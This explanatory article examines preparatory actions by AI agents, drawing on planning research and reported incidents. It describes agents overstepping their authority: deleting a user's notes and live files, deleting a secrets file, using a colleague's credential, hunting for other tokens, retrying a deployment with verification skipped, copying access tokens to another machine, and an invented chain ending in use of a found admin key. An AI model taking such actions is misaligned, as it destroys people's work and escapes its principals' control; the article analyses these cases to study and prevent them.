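# Preparatory actions by autonomous AI agents

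## What a preparatory action is

An AI agent is a language model connected to software, called a harness, that lets it run commands, edit files and use other programs. Many of an agent's actions are preparatory, meaning that the agent takes them because they make a later step possible, easier or more likely to succeed. For example, an agent might free disk space before copying a file, or log in before publishing a change. Most preparatory actions are routine, and agents would finish very little without them, but a few destroy things people wanted to keep.

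A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, described such a case in *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a bug report about a July 2026 build. The user had asked the agent to rename two repositories on GitHub, a site that stores code and its history, and to make a zip archive for release. To make the archive, the agent ran a packaging script it had written in an earlier session. The script emptied its output folder before copying in the release files. The agent's command didn't specify an output folder, so the script used its default, which was the folder where the user kept a live collection of notes (daily entries, projects and tasks), and deleted them all. The agent then tried to restore the folder from the user's private copy on GitHub, but that copy contained only the folder's basic structure because the user had deliberately kept personal notes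 out of it.

This is the user's own account. A Cursor employee who replied accepted it and explained that the editor's deletion checks do not cover the contents of scripts the agent runs, but did not mention examining any logs. If the account is right, the deletion was an ordinary build step applied to the wrong folder. Build scripts often empty their output folder first so that files left over from the last build don't end up in the new archive.

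TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* covers a similar case, which a developer described on Reddit. The developer had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rebuild a "mirror", a test copy of a live project. The existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to remove the old contents. This time the agent picked the right folder, but TechRadar's *I broke something* adds that the folder contained 614 "junctions", Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another place on the disk. Here they pointed to the live files that the developer had told the agent to leave alone. The script followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, of which 48,218 were live work. The developer has since deleted the post, so this case too rests on one person's word.

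### The basic terms

Suppose someone asks an agent to run tonight's data export. The export needs 60 GB of free disk space, a valid credential (a password, key or token that proves who is calling) and write access to the destination folder. These are preconditions, which are conditions that must be true before the agent can carry out a step. Researchers in automated planning write preconditions as logical formulas, but the plain sense is enough here.

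The person who asked for the export is the principal, the person or organization on whose behalf the agent acts. The term comes from agency law. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases a test of AI agents on the American Law Institute's definition, under which an agent acts "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control".

The word "because" in the definition means that whether an action is preparatory depends on the agent's reason for taking it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, includes the example of a user who asks the assistant to delete old promotional emails. The deletion is the task in that example. If an agent deleted the same emails to make room in the mailbox for a large attachment, the deletion would be preparatory, even though the command and the result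 would be the same. A rough test is whether the agent would still have a reason to take the action if the principal cancelled the later step. For example, if the export were cancelled, the agent would have no reason to free 60 GB.

A side effect is a change in the world that the task did not call for. OpenAI uses the term more broadly and counts any ticket purchase, even one within an agreed plan. In the narrower sense, a flight the user asked for is the result, and a newsletter subscription that came with it is a side effect. A preparation can do its job and still have terrible side effects, as in the mirror clean-up, which did remove the old mirror.

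An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without unreasonable effort or expense, and that depends on the surroundings as much as on the command. When the packaging script emptied the notes folder, the same line of code was reversible for the scaffold, which was still on GitHub, but irreversible for the notes unless Google Drive had kept older versions. An agent can't always tell from a file's name whether deleting it would be reversible. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two were junk. Another, named .env.old, looked like junk but was the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system, and three of the four agents deleted it.

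### Establishing, clearing and holding a condition

An agent establishes a condition when it makes something true that was not true before, such as by obtaining a credential, creating a folder or installing a package. It clears a condition when it removes something that would block a later step, such as a file, process, lock or rule. It holds a condition when it keeps something true until the step that needs it, such as by keeping a database table locked so that no other program changes the data before the export reads them.

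The difference between clearing and establishing matters, even though removing a write protection could logically count as establishing that the file is writable, because whatever an agent clears was already there, and often somebody put it there. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) sets up a coding session in which the agent has to edit one particular file and gets an error that the file system is read-only. The agent can stop, or it can change the file's settings and carry on. The protection might be a forgotten leftover or a colleague's way of keeping people out, and the error message is the same in both cases. Sometimes the obstacle is a safety check. In an incident from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips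 verification.

Establishing goes wrong when the agent obtains something meant for someone or something else. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files and environment variables (settings that programs read when they start) for other tokens. Any token it found might have belonged to a different job.

The problem with holding a condition is how long the hold lasts. An agent could reserve space for the export by creating a 60 GB placeholder file in the afternoon, but no other program could use that space until the agent deleted the file. If the agent crashed at eleven, the file would remain. An agent asked to hold a condition can also end up establishing new ones. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report of a case in which a user asked its model GPT-5.6 Sol only to keep a job alive. When the job stalled, the model copied access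 tokens to a remote machine to restart it.

### How closely a preparation belongs to the task

Preparations of any form differ in how closely they are tied to the task. A preparation is requested if the principal named it, as in "delete the June exports, then run tonight's". It is necessary if nobody mentioned it but the step it prepares for cannot run without it. It is convenient if the step could run without it but it makes the step quicker, tidier or safer. It is speculative if the agent does it before any task needs it, for example by collecting credentials in case a later job requires them.

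A task can require a condition without requiring the particular action that meets it. The export needs 60 GB of free space, but if the disk has three old folders that are each large enough, deleting any one of them will do, so no single deletion is necessary. Anyone who explains afterwards that the agent "had to" delete the backups is probably confusing the necessary condition with one of several ways to meet it.

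Judged this way, the deletion in the Cursor case was merely convenient. The script needed an output folder with no old files in it, and a new folder would have worked. In the bug report, the user proposes using a separate folder for release builds and making the live notes read-only.

OpenAI's guidelines contain a distinction similar to the one between necessary and convenient steps. The assistant may pursue goals only in ways "directly stated or logically dictated by the instructions". Under the same guidelines, the user and assistant agree on a scope in advance, including which sub-goals the assistant may pursue and which side effects are acceptable, so they can still agree to allow convenient steps.

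These rules are hard to apply to speculative preparation. OpenAI bars its models from accumulating computing power, data or credentials as an end in itself, and allows it only where it is "strictly instrumental" to following instructions. An agent that gathers credentials for future jobs is arguably meeting that condition, but nobody has given it the instructions yet. Another OpenAI rule covers most such cases by listing resource acquisition among the high-risk activities that need explicit authorization.

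### Being able to and being allowed to

An agent may lack the authority to take a preparatory action even when the action is necessary. Authority is what the principal has agreed, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent may do, while permission is what the computer system technically lets it do. For example, an agent may have permission to delete a file without having the authority to do so.

An agent may be able to do far more than its user has authorized. On Windows, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Critical incident*, any command that the editor lets its agent run has the user's own permissions across the whole disk. The agent that packaged the release archive on a Windows machine could therefore have deleted anything its user could, including tax records and photographs, although the user had agreed only to two new names and a zip file. Zhang and colleagues design their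 test around this difference. In every task, the agent is technically able to take the unauthorized action but can also finish the job without it.

Overstepping means acting outside one's authority in pursuit of the assigned task, with no attacker involved, whether or not it causes harm. Zhang and colleagues begin with a woman who asks her agent which emails in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent sends her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few messages. The deleted messages are advertisements she didn't want, but the agent has still overstepped because she asked only for suggestions and it made the decision for her.

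An agent can also overstep without changing anything. Qu and colleagues call an action "overeager" if the prompt doesn't explicitly or implicitly authorize it and it either changes the state of the system or reads from a fixed list of sensitive places, such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. By that definition, an agent that looks through someone's keys for a way past a login error has overstepped even if it never uses one.

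It is often hard to tell why an agent overstepped. Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, from honest mistakes, in which it misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by assuming a shared resource is its own. The Cursor deletion looks more like a mistake about the target, but the bug report includes none of the model's reasoning, so it could also have been overeager behaviour. The distinction makes little difference to the question of authority, because the user had not agreed to the deletion of that folder either way.

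It is harder to say how much a request authorizes by implication, though agency law has long-standing answers. Anthropic and OpenAI start from different defaults. Anthropic runs an automatic check on Claude Code's riskier commands and instructs it to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. OpenAI, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. The two approaches are probably closer in practice than they sound, since Anthropic lets its agent read files and edit those inside the project without the check.

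### Modest and drastic ways to prepare the export

Suppose the disk for tonight's export has only 45 GB free, the export's credential expired yesterday, and the destination folder rejects the export's account. The agent can fix each problem in at least two ways.

| Condition | A modest way | A drastic way |
|---|---|---|
| 60 GB of free space | Delete temporary files left over from the agent's own earlier runs | Delete the oldest backups |
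| A valid credential | Ask the principal to renew the expired one | Use a colleague's credential from a nearby configuration file |
| Write access to the folder | Ask the folder's owner to admit the export's account | Change the folder's settings so that every account can write to it |

All six actions can work, because the export program only has to log in and write its data. It runs equally well after the actions in either column, so a test that checked only whether the export finished would give both the same score. The actions in the drastic column harm other people, often later, such as whoever needs the backups next month or the colleague whose name is in the log beside an export they never ran.

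Lim and Neo tested whether coding agents would use a colleague's credential. In their scenario, the user asks the agent to publish some code, the system rejects the agent's own credential, and a nearby file contains a valid one belonging to a named colleague. Each of the three models they tested used the colleague's credential in at least one run.

Drastic methods also tend to be quick. Deleting a backup takes one command, while asking the folder's owner means waiting for an answer, which may not come until morning if the request is sent late in the evening. Starting early leaves time to wait, but all three conditions must be true when the export begins. Space that is free at six may be gone by midnight, and a short-lived token that the principal renews in the afternoon can expire before the export uses it.

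## How an agent works out what must come first

A user who asks for an export rarely lists everything it needs, so the agent has to work out the missing conditions itself. Programs did this long before language models. In the late 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon devised means-ends analysis, the core method of their General Problem Solver. The program found a difference between the current situation and the goal, then looked for an action that would reduce it. If that action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal, and the program repeated the process. Tonight's export needs 60 GB and only 45 GB is free, so the difference is 15 GB, and any action that frees 15 GB will remove it.

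The General Problem Solver needed its programmers to supply a table of the actions that reduce each kind of difference. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described a planner that could find the relevant actions without such a table, meant for a robot that moves around and rearranges objects. The planner used a short description of each action, which listed the action's preconditions, the facts it adds (those that become true) and the facts it deletes (those that stop being true, or that the planner can no longer rely on).

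Anything on neither list stays as it was. Nilsson and Fikes adopted this rule because an earlier system needed separate statements about what each action left unchanged, such as that objects stay put when the robot moves, and might have to prove them again after every step. The rule saves a lot of work, but a plan is reliable only if the lists are accurate. If whoever described "delete the folder" forgot that the folder holds the only copy of a report, the planner will keep treating the report as available.

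### Working backwards from a goal

The usual teaching example is the blocks world, which has a table, a few blocks and a hand that can lift one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it, and the hand can move only a clear block. At the start, block C sits on block A, while A and B stand on the table. In STRIPS form, three of the possible moves look like this:

| Move | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
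|---|---|---|---|
| C from A to the table | C is on A; C is clear | C is on the table; A is clear | C is on A |
| B from the table to C | B is on the table; B is clear; C is clear | B is on C | B is on the table; C is clear |
| A from the table to B | A is on the table; A is clear; B is clear | A is on B | A is on the table; B is clear |

Suppose the goal is to have A on B. Working backwards, the planner looks for a move that adds "A is on B" and finds the move of A from the table to B. Two of that move's preconditions already hold, since A is on the table and B is clear. But A isn't clear, because C is on top of it, so clearing A becomes the next goal. The planner looks for a move that adds "A is clear" and finds the move of C to the table, whose preconditions both hold. With no goals left, the planner reverses the order of the moves it found to get the plan: put C on the table, then put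 A on B.

Moving C is a preparatory action that clears a condition. C is in the plan only because it is in the way.

Working backwards keeps the search small, because many moves may be possible at the start but usually only a few add anything the goal needs. But the planner has very little information about the objects it moves. If somebody put C on A for a reason, the descriptions in the table don't include that reason.

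### When one preparation undoes another

This method can fail when a goal has two parts. Suppose the blocks start in the same position, the user wants A on B and B on C, and the planner finishes one part before it begins the other.

If the planner begins with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. Now it has to put B on C, but it can't lift B while A is on top. It has to take A off again, undoing the part of the goal it has just achieved. If it begins with B on C, it can do that at once, because both blocks are clear. But A is then underneath C and B, and the planner has to take B off C to reach it. Neither order works, although there is an easy solution in three moves. The planner puts C on the table to prepare for A on B, breaks off to put B on C, and then goes back to put A on B.

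Researchers call this the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who identified it during his doctoral research. His thesis, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, presents HACKER, a program that searched a library of stored procedures for one that fitted the problem and wrote a new one if it found none.

Partial-order planners solve the anomaly by putting off decisions about order. Such a planner keeps a set of actions, any ordering constraints it has found necessary, and causal links that record what each action is for. Each link connects an action that makes a condition true to the action that needs it. Another action threatens the link if it would delete the condition and could still fall between the two. The planner removes the threat by placing that action before the first or after the second.

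In the anomaly, B has to be clear when the hand moves it onto C. B is clear from the start, so the planner records a link from the starting position to that move. Putting A on B threatens the link because it would cover B. That move can't happen before the start, so it has to happen after B has moved. Putting B on C is also a threat, because it would cover C, which has to be clear when the hand lifts it off A. So B has to move after C does. With these two constraints, the only possible order is to move C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

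The export can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent renews the expired credential, and the login program stores the new token in a cache folder. The agent then empties the cache folders to free the last few gigabytes, which deletes the token. Emptying the cache threatens the link between renewing the credential and running the export. The agent can't wait until after the export to empty the cache, because the export needs the space, so it should empty the cache before renewing the credential.

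Causal links protect only what some step in the plan needs. Deleting the June backup to free 15 GB creates no threat, because no step of the export uses that backup. The planner would detect a conflict only if "the June backup exists" were part of the goal, and people asking for an export don't usually think to add that.

### Conditions nobody listed

So far the planner has had complete descriptions. Textbook planners also assume that the starting situation is fully known, that an action always has the same effect, and that nothing else changes the world. None of these assumptions holds on a shared server, because other programs write to its disk all day. Even a planner that could monitor all those programs would have trouble listing every precondition, because the list has no natural end.

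AI researchers call this the qualification problem. The standard illustration, from *Circumscription* (McCarthy, 1996), the web edition of a 1980 paper, is about crossing a river in a rowing boat. There must be oars and rowlocks, they must be unbroken, and the oars must fit the rowlocks. However long the list gets, somebody can think of another requirement. The same is true of the export, which needs not only space, a credential and write access but also a network connection, a file name the destination allows, a clock accurate enough for the server to accept its token, and no other program holding a lock on the same table.

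One response is to assume that the known facts are all the relevant ones until something shows otherwise. Circumscription is a formal rule for drawing conclusions on that basis, and McCarthy treats the conclusions as conjectures. He notes that a program that has made a plan this way might carry it out immediately or first look for facts that would change it. An agent with a command line can often do this quickly, for example by running one command to see how much disk space is free. But the agent can check only the conditions it has thought of, and it discovers many of the others when a step fails. A failure is useful because it points to a condition that is actually missing, but it can come late, for example if the export runs for three hours before the disk fills up.

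*Progress Report* (Sussman, 1973) describes HACKER, a program that learns from failures what must come first. When HACKER tries to put block A on block B while block C is still on A, the basic move returns an "UNSATISFIED PREREQUISITE" error along with the missing fact, that C must not be on A. HACKER traces the error to a note in its own code that lists what the move needs, writes code to bring those conditions about, inserts it before the move and carries on. The routine it writes for clearing a block also works on taller piles.

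Making room on a block was harder than clearing one, because no single method always worked. In Sussman's design, HACKER first tries to remove clutter, meaning anything on the block that it has not marked as protected. It protects the conditions it has just achieved, such as the position of a block it placed for another part of the goal. If that fails to make room, it tries pushing the blocks already there towards the edge. This definition of clutter does no harm in the blocks world, because nobody else is using the blocks, but on a shared disk it would cover every file the agent had no use for.

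### From "disk full" to another machine

An agent built on a language model usually works from the user's request, descriptions of its tools, and whatever the model learned from manuals, forum answers and code during training, rather than from lists of preconditions and effects. The harness runs each command the model writes and returns the output, which the model uses to write the next command. If the output is an error message, the model has to infer which condition is unmet and work out how to meet it.

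Some systems are built around this loop. *SWE-rebench* (2025) presents a pipeline that collects programming tasks for testing agents and must install each task's software automatically. A language model picks out the files most likely to contain installation instructions and writes a recipe from them. If the recipe fails, the model analyses the failure and revises the recipe. By contrast, one system tested in *EnvPilot* (2026), a study of setup agents, retrieves the documentation and writes a complete setup script in one go. It can't correct itself because it gets no feedback from the machine.

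HACKER's errors identified the missing fact exactly, but ordinary error messages are vaguer. On Linux, "No space left on device" normally means the disk is full. The same message appears when the disk has run out of inodes, the records that describe individual files, and in that case deleting one enormous file won't help. Even if the disk is full, the agent still has to choose whether to delete something, compress the export, write it to another disk, or tell the user that there isn't enough room.

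Suppose tonight's export stops with that message, and the agent concludes that it needs to free 15 GB. It lists the largest files on the disk and finds a 20 GB log belonging to a reporting service. It deletes the log, but the free space doesn't change. Linux doesn't free a deleted file's space while a program has the file open, and the reporting service is still writing to the log.

The agent's new subgoal is to make the service release the file, so it tries to restart the service. This fails because only administrators can restart it. Getting administrator rights becomes the next subgoal. The agent searches nearby files and finds a deployment script, which shows that administrators restart the service from a separate management server. The script also contains the login key for that server, and the agent uses it.

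The user asked only for an export. The agent has now deleted another team's log, logged in to a server the user never mentioned, and gained the ability to interrupt a service that other people depend on. It inferred that the export needed space, that freeing the space depended on the service releasing the log, and that restarting the service took administrator rights. Each inference was reasonable, but that doesn't settle whether the user's authority covers every step. The disk example is invented, but OpenAI's case of GPT-5.6 Sol, which copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart a stalled job, looks like a real example of the same kind of reasoning.

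When deleting the log freed no space, the agent could have gone back and reconsidered writing the export to a different disk. A classical planner keeps track of the alternatives it hasn't tried and returns to them when it reaches a dead end. A language-model agent has no such record unless it writes one. The latest error also comes last in its input, which probably makes the agent more likely to try to fix that error than to return to an earlier alternative.

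Turning back also helps an agent less when it explores by acting. Nilsson and Fikes distinguish between applying an action to the planner's model of the world during planning and running the routine that makes the robot move. A planner can discard bad ideas it has tried only in its model, but if the agent on the server decides not to restart the service, the log is still gone.

### Tests of precondition reasoning

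One way to test whether a language model can identify preconditions is to describe a situation and an action, then ask whether the action is possible. *ProRAC* (2025), which presents a method for having a model track a changing situation, uses questions of this kind from three benchmarks. The benchmarks cover tasks such as stacking blocks, driving trucks and operating satellites. The model has to judge whether all of an action's preconditions hold, so it can get the answer wrong by overlooking just one.

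*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) divides planning into smaller skills. It uses ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 questions, 130 for each of eight skills. One skill is telling which actions are possible in a given situation, and another is working out what will be true after an action. A third, landmark detection, is the closest to identifying necessary preparations. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan. Having 60 GB free is a landmark for an export that can only go to this disk, but the June backup being gone isn't.

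The study tests models on the questions under three conditions. In the first, the examples in the prompt show only final answers, which encourages the model to answer immediately. In the second, the examples include worked reasoning, and the model thinks before answering. In the third, the model works inside a coding agent that can read and write files. Its instructions are to write down the states it explores, because planning often means backing out of dead ends. The study presents its results as evidence for two distinct planning abilities. If that is right, a single planning score could hide a weakness in one of them.

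A model can answer such questions correctly and still act without checking. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), the agent must solve a planning problem one action at a time. Its instructions are to study the problem and the available actions first, and to look up the current state whenever it is unsure of a fact, such as whether block B is clear. Any action with an unmet precondition ends the episode. In one version, a critic reviews every action before it runs. The agent can also declare that the problem has no solution.

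That rule is much harsher than an ordinary command line, where a failed command often does no harm and gives the agent information. But it stops the agent from succeeding by trial and error, and an agent also needs to check first when it is about to do something irreversible.

Language models can also supply preconditions to classical planners. *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals* (2025) describes one problem on which classical planners examined about 275,000 states and took 50 to 55 seconds to find a seven-step plan. A single call to a language model produced a valid seven-step plan in 1.1 seconds. The classical planners also became fast once the researchers gave them a few preconditions proposed by a language model. Because this is only one problem, and a hard one for classical planners, it shows that a model's guesses about preconditions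 can be very useful, but not how often they are right.

### Tests of environment setup

Before an agent can fix a bug in a software project, it usually has to get the project running by installing everything the code depends on. Researchers have tested agents on this setup work alone. *DeployBench* (2026) describes setup as still a bottleneck, because software versions can become incompatible over time and a project may depend on Python packages, system libraries and graphics-card drivers. The agent has to find what is missing at several levels of the machine, and an error that appears at one level may be caused by a problem at another.

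*EnvBench* (2025) tests setup on 994 repositories (project folders with their history) in Python, Java and Kotlin. One earlier benchmark had 40 Python repositories, and another had 10 for each of five languages. EnvBench leaves out repositories that a simple fixed script can configure, so an agent's score probably understates how well it would do on an ordinary mix of projects.

*SetupX* (2026) selects 100 of the 329 Python repositories in EnvBench. It keeps projects that came with tests, sorts them by difficulty using a trial run with an agent, and then samples across fields and levels of maturity. The final set has 44 repositories of low difficulty, 37 of medium and 19 of high. The low group includes lark, which has very few dependencies and installs easily.

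SetupX also has a track of tasks that span several repositories, and people review the results by hand. They grade each family of tasks as full, mostly, partial or shallow by checking whether the copy of the code is intact, the package installs, its modules are available, the testing program can find the tests, and the dependencies are consistent with one another. SetupBench, another benchmark that *DeployBench* discusses, starts the agent in a Linux sandbox and uses fixed commands to decide whether it succeeded.

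Sandboxes and containers, which are isolated, disposable environments, make these tests repeatable. They also remove most of the risk of preparation, because nobody keeps notes, backups or a colleague's login in them. As with the export, a test that checks only the result doesn't distinguish an agent that resolves a version conflict by deleting every package and starting again from one that changes a single version number. A high score is good evidence that an agent can find and meet missing conditions, but it doesn't show which method the agent would choose on a machine that people use.

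The same gap could affect training. *DeployBench* mentions two systems, HerAgent and DockSmith, that treat building an environment as a skill for agents to learn. If agents practise that skill only in disposable containers, and the reward depends only on whether the software runs, they have no reason to prefer the modest method.

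## When preparing in advance is worth the cost

An agent that knows what a later step will need still has to decide whether to prepare for it now. Preparing takes effort, the later step may never happen, and the preparation may cause someone else more trouble than it saves. Robotics researchers study a simplified version of this choice, in which a robot gets one household task at a time and has to decide how much effort to spend preparing for the tasks that may follow.

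### Planning for the next task too

*Anticipatory Planning* (Dhakal, Talukder and Stein, 2023) describes a robot that has to clear a plate from a dining table. The quickest solution is to move the plate to a desk. But the robot's next task may involve the desk, or washing the plate, and either would be easier if the plate were already in the kitchen sink.

Ordinary planners choose the desk because they minimize the cost of the current task alone. Dhakal and colleagues call such planning myopic. Their own method, anticipatory planning, compares the end states in which the current task is done and chooses the one with the lowest total of two costs:

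best end state = the s in G that minimizes C(s₀, s) + A(s)

Here s₀ is the state at the start, G is the set of states in which the current task is complete, and C(s₀, s) is the cost of the cheapest plan that leads from s₀ to s. A(s) is the anticipatory cost, which is the expected cost of the next task if it starts from s:

A(s) = Σ P(t) × C(s, t)

The sum covers every task t that might come next. P(t) is the probability of that task, and C(s, t) is the cost of completing it from s.

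Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trip to the desk takes 2 minutes and the trip to the sink takes 3. The next task will be either washing the plate, which takes 7 minutes from the desk and 4 from the sink, or something unrelated that takes 5 minutes from either place. If the two tasks are equally likely, the expected total is 8 minutes with the desk and 7.5 with the sink, so the longer trip is worth making. If the chance of washing is only 20%, the desk is the better choice, with an expected total of 7.4 minutes compared with 7.8 for the sink.

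The formula looks only one task ahead, because the number of possible task sequences soon becomes unmanageable. Preparation, in this framework, is the case where the robot has no current task. There is no G to stay within and no immediate cost to add, so the robot looks for the state with the lowest anticipatory cost of all:

prepared state = the s, out of all possible states, that minimizes A(s)

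Calculating A(s) exactly means solving every possible next task from every state the planner considers, which takes too long while the robot is working. Dhakal and colleagues did that work beforehand. They sampled 200 states in each of 250 training environments, solved the possible tasks from each state with an ordinary planner, and trained a graph neural network to predict the average cost. A graph neural network takes linked items as input, in this case a room, the places in it and the objects in those places. When the robot is given a task, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan for it, considers other places to put the objects it moves, and picks the option with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost.

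In one test, a robot moved blocks between coloured regions in a version of the blocks world. Over 32,000 tasks, in sequences of ten, the average cost per task was 827.8 with myopic planning and 785.1 with anticipatory planning, a reduction of 5%. When the robot could also prepare the room before the first task, the cost fell to 735.9, 11% lower than with myopic planning.

The formula for preparation treats work done in idle time as free, so the 11% figure leaves out what the preparation cost. Preparing saved the anticipatory planner about 49 units per task, or 492 over ten tasks, which gives a rough break-even point. If rearranging the room cost more than that, a little over 60% of the cost of one average task, the robot would have done better to skip it. Without preparation, the anticipatory planner still tidied as it went, and by the tenth task its costs were close to those of the planner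 that had prepared.

### Larger homes, restaurants and cabinets

*Anticipatory Planning for Performant Long-Lived Robot in Large-Scale Home-Like Environments* (Talukder, Arnob and Stein, 2024) extended the method to simulated homes and restaurants. *Anticipatory Task and Motion Planning* (Dhakal, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) extended it to problems where an object's exact position matters, such as when a mug blocks the bowls behind it. The table gives the average cost per task in each setting. The units differ between rows, so costs can only be compared within a row.

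| Setting | Myopic | Anticipatory | Prepared, then myopic | Prepared, then anticipatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 827.8 | 785.1 | 779.0 | 735.9 |
| Homes | 260.1 | 246.1 | 155.7 | 154.5 |
| Restaurants | 1,139.1 | 780.6 | 727.9 | 654.7 |
| Reaching objects among obstacles | 56.1 | 37.8 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Loading and unloading a cabinet | 283.2 | 235.8 | 267.7 | 219.9 |

The value of preparing varies widely. Among obstacles, it cut the cost by 83%, because the robot could arrange the objects in a rough ring and then reach any of them without moving another. In the cabinet, it reduced the myopic planner's cost by only 5%, because that planner kept putting things back in the wrong places, which gradually undid the benefit. Even when preparation lowers the average cost, it doesn't help with every task. In the homes and restaurants, it lowered the cost of about 80% of tasks.

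These planners all learned their cost estimates from a known list of tasks. *Anticipate & Act* (Arora, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to predict upcoming tasks from examples of a household's routine. A classical planner then plans for the current and predicted tasks together, so that an agent getting milk for coffee can also fetch the breakfast ingredients on the same trip to the fridge. With six predicted tasks, execution time fell by 31%.

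An agent can prepare too much even when the preparation harms nobody. In *Anticipate, Adapt, Act* (Dash, Kaura and colleagues, 2026), a robot prepares for accidents, for example by putting a mop near a glass that an unsteady person might drop. One setting controls how much weight the robot's planner gives to preventing and recovering from failures, compared with finishing the task. As the researchers raised this weight, failures became rarer and then more common again.

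### A rule for a single preparatory step

An agent deciding whether to empty a cache doesn't have to search through every possible state of the disk. It can compare just two, the disk as it is and the disk after the deletion. If there is only one later step to consider, anticipatory planning (with the cost of preparing put back in, and a term for other people added) reduces to a short rule. Prepare if:

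p × q × D > c + h

- p is the probability that the later step happens.
- q is the probability that the condition still holds by then.
- D is what the preparation saves if the step happens and the condition holds.
- c is the cost of preparing.
- h is the expected harm to other people, meaning the probability of harm multiplied by its size.

An agent that prepares in advance incurs c and risks h whatever happens later, but it gets D only if the later step goes ahead and the condition it prepared still holds.

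Suppose an agent is considering deleting some cache folders to make room for tonight's export. The numbers here are invented. The export has an 80% chance of going ahead, and if it does, there is a 90% chance that the space will still be free. Deleting the folders takes 2 minutes, and having the space ready would save 30. But there is a 5% chance that one of the folders holds something a colleague can't regenerate, in which case the colleague would lose 8 hours of work.

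| Quantity | Calculation | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving | 0.8 × 0.9 × 30 | 21.6 |
| Cost of preparing | | −2 |
| Expected harm | 0.05 × 480 | −24 |
| Net value | | −4.4 |

The agent should leave the caches alone. If it ignored h but used the same values for everything else, it would get +19.6 and delete them.

Preparation can also help others, which makes h negative. *Courteous Anticipation* (Talukder, Phillips and Stein, 2026) simulates a restaurant with a robot cook, a server and a cleaner, where only the cleaner can wash dishes. A "selfish" planner, which counts only the acting robot's own future tasks, has the cleaner leave a dirty bowl on a shared surface. A "courteous" planner adds up the expected costs of all three robots and has the cleaner wash the bowl first. Courteous planning lowered total cost by 6.7% compared with selfish planning and by 20.5% compared with myopic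 planning. The advantage over selfish planning disappeared when robots could ask each other for help at no cost.

Another experiment used a cleaner with no tasks of its own, which had up to 100 seconds after every two tasks to prepare the room for the cook and the server. The average time per task fell from 507 seconds to 263. Even if that figure excludes the cleaner's time, which is at most 50 seconds per task, most of the reduction remains.

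If h is zero, the decision is usually easy. *Aegis* (2025) describes customer-service agents that almost always look up a customer's profile and then the customer's orders, so the system can return both after the first request. If the guess is wrong, the agent has only processed some extra text. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), a language model uses idle time to work through a document or problem before anyone asks about it, which helps most when the question is easy to predict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the model then needs about five times less computation after the question arrives to reach the same accuracy.

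### Checking or asking first

The agent with the caches can do better by checking the folders first than by deleting them blindly or leaving them alone. Suppose the check takes 3 minutes and always shows correctly whether the folders contain anybody's work. In 95% of cases it finds nothing, and the agent deletes the folders for a gain of 19.6 minutes. In the other 5% the agent leaves them alone and gains nothing. The average net gain is 0.95 × 19.6 − 3, or about 15.6 minutes. Without the check, the agent can do no better than zero on average, so the check would be worth running even if it took 18 minutes.

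Few real checks are perfect, and if this one caught only four out of five folders that contained someone's work, its net value would fall to about +11. A glance at the file names would probably catch fewer, as the .env.old file in Qu and colleagues' test suggests.

The agent can also use the rule to decide what to ask its principal. The useful question is whether anyone needs the files in those folders. Asking whether tonight's export is still going ahead would help less. A yes would raise the expected saving to 0.9 × 30, or 27 minutes, against 26 minutes of cost and harm. That gain of 1 minute has an 80% chance of occurring, so the question is worth 0.8 minutes, which hardly justifies the interruption.

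Checks can also take a lot of time and compute, so it makes sense to save them for actions that an agent can't undo. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a cheap model does the work and a stronger model reviews it. The cheap model can read anything without approval, because a wrong read does little harm, but it has to stop for review before changing anything.

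### Waiting until more is known

Sometimes an agent will learn whether its preparation is needed without having to ask. Arora and colleagues interrupted their simulated robot while it was preparing breakfast and told it that the user had an urgent meeting and no longer wanted the meal. The robot put the vegetables back. It could not have restored fruit it had already cut, and it would have lost very little by waiting to cut it.

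Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value. If the agent leaves the caches in place at six o'clock, it can still choose at eleven whether to delete them. Suppose the colleague will reply by nine and the principal will confirm the export by eleven. The agent can then delete the caches just before the export, and only if both answers allow it. The space has no time to fill up again, so q is close to 1. The net value is 0.8 × 0.95 × 28, or about +21.3 minutes, compared with −4.4 minutes for deleting at six.

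Waiting helps only if the information arrives in time and could change the decision. Both conditions hold in systems that try to save time by guessing an agent's next tool call and running it early, because the agent's real choice usually comes soon and may differ from the guess. *Speculative Actions* (2025) therefore limits early calls to those the system can reverse if the guess was wrong. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) assumes that early calls change nothing, and lists placing an order or sending a message as cases that would need extra safeguards, such as a dry run or human confirmation.

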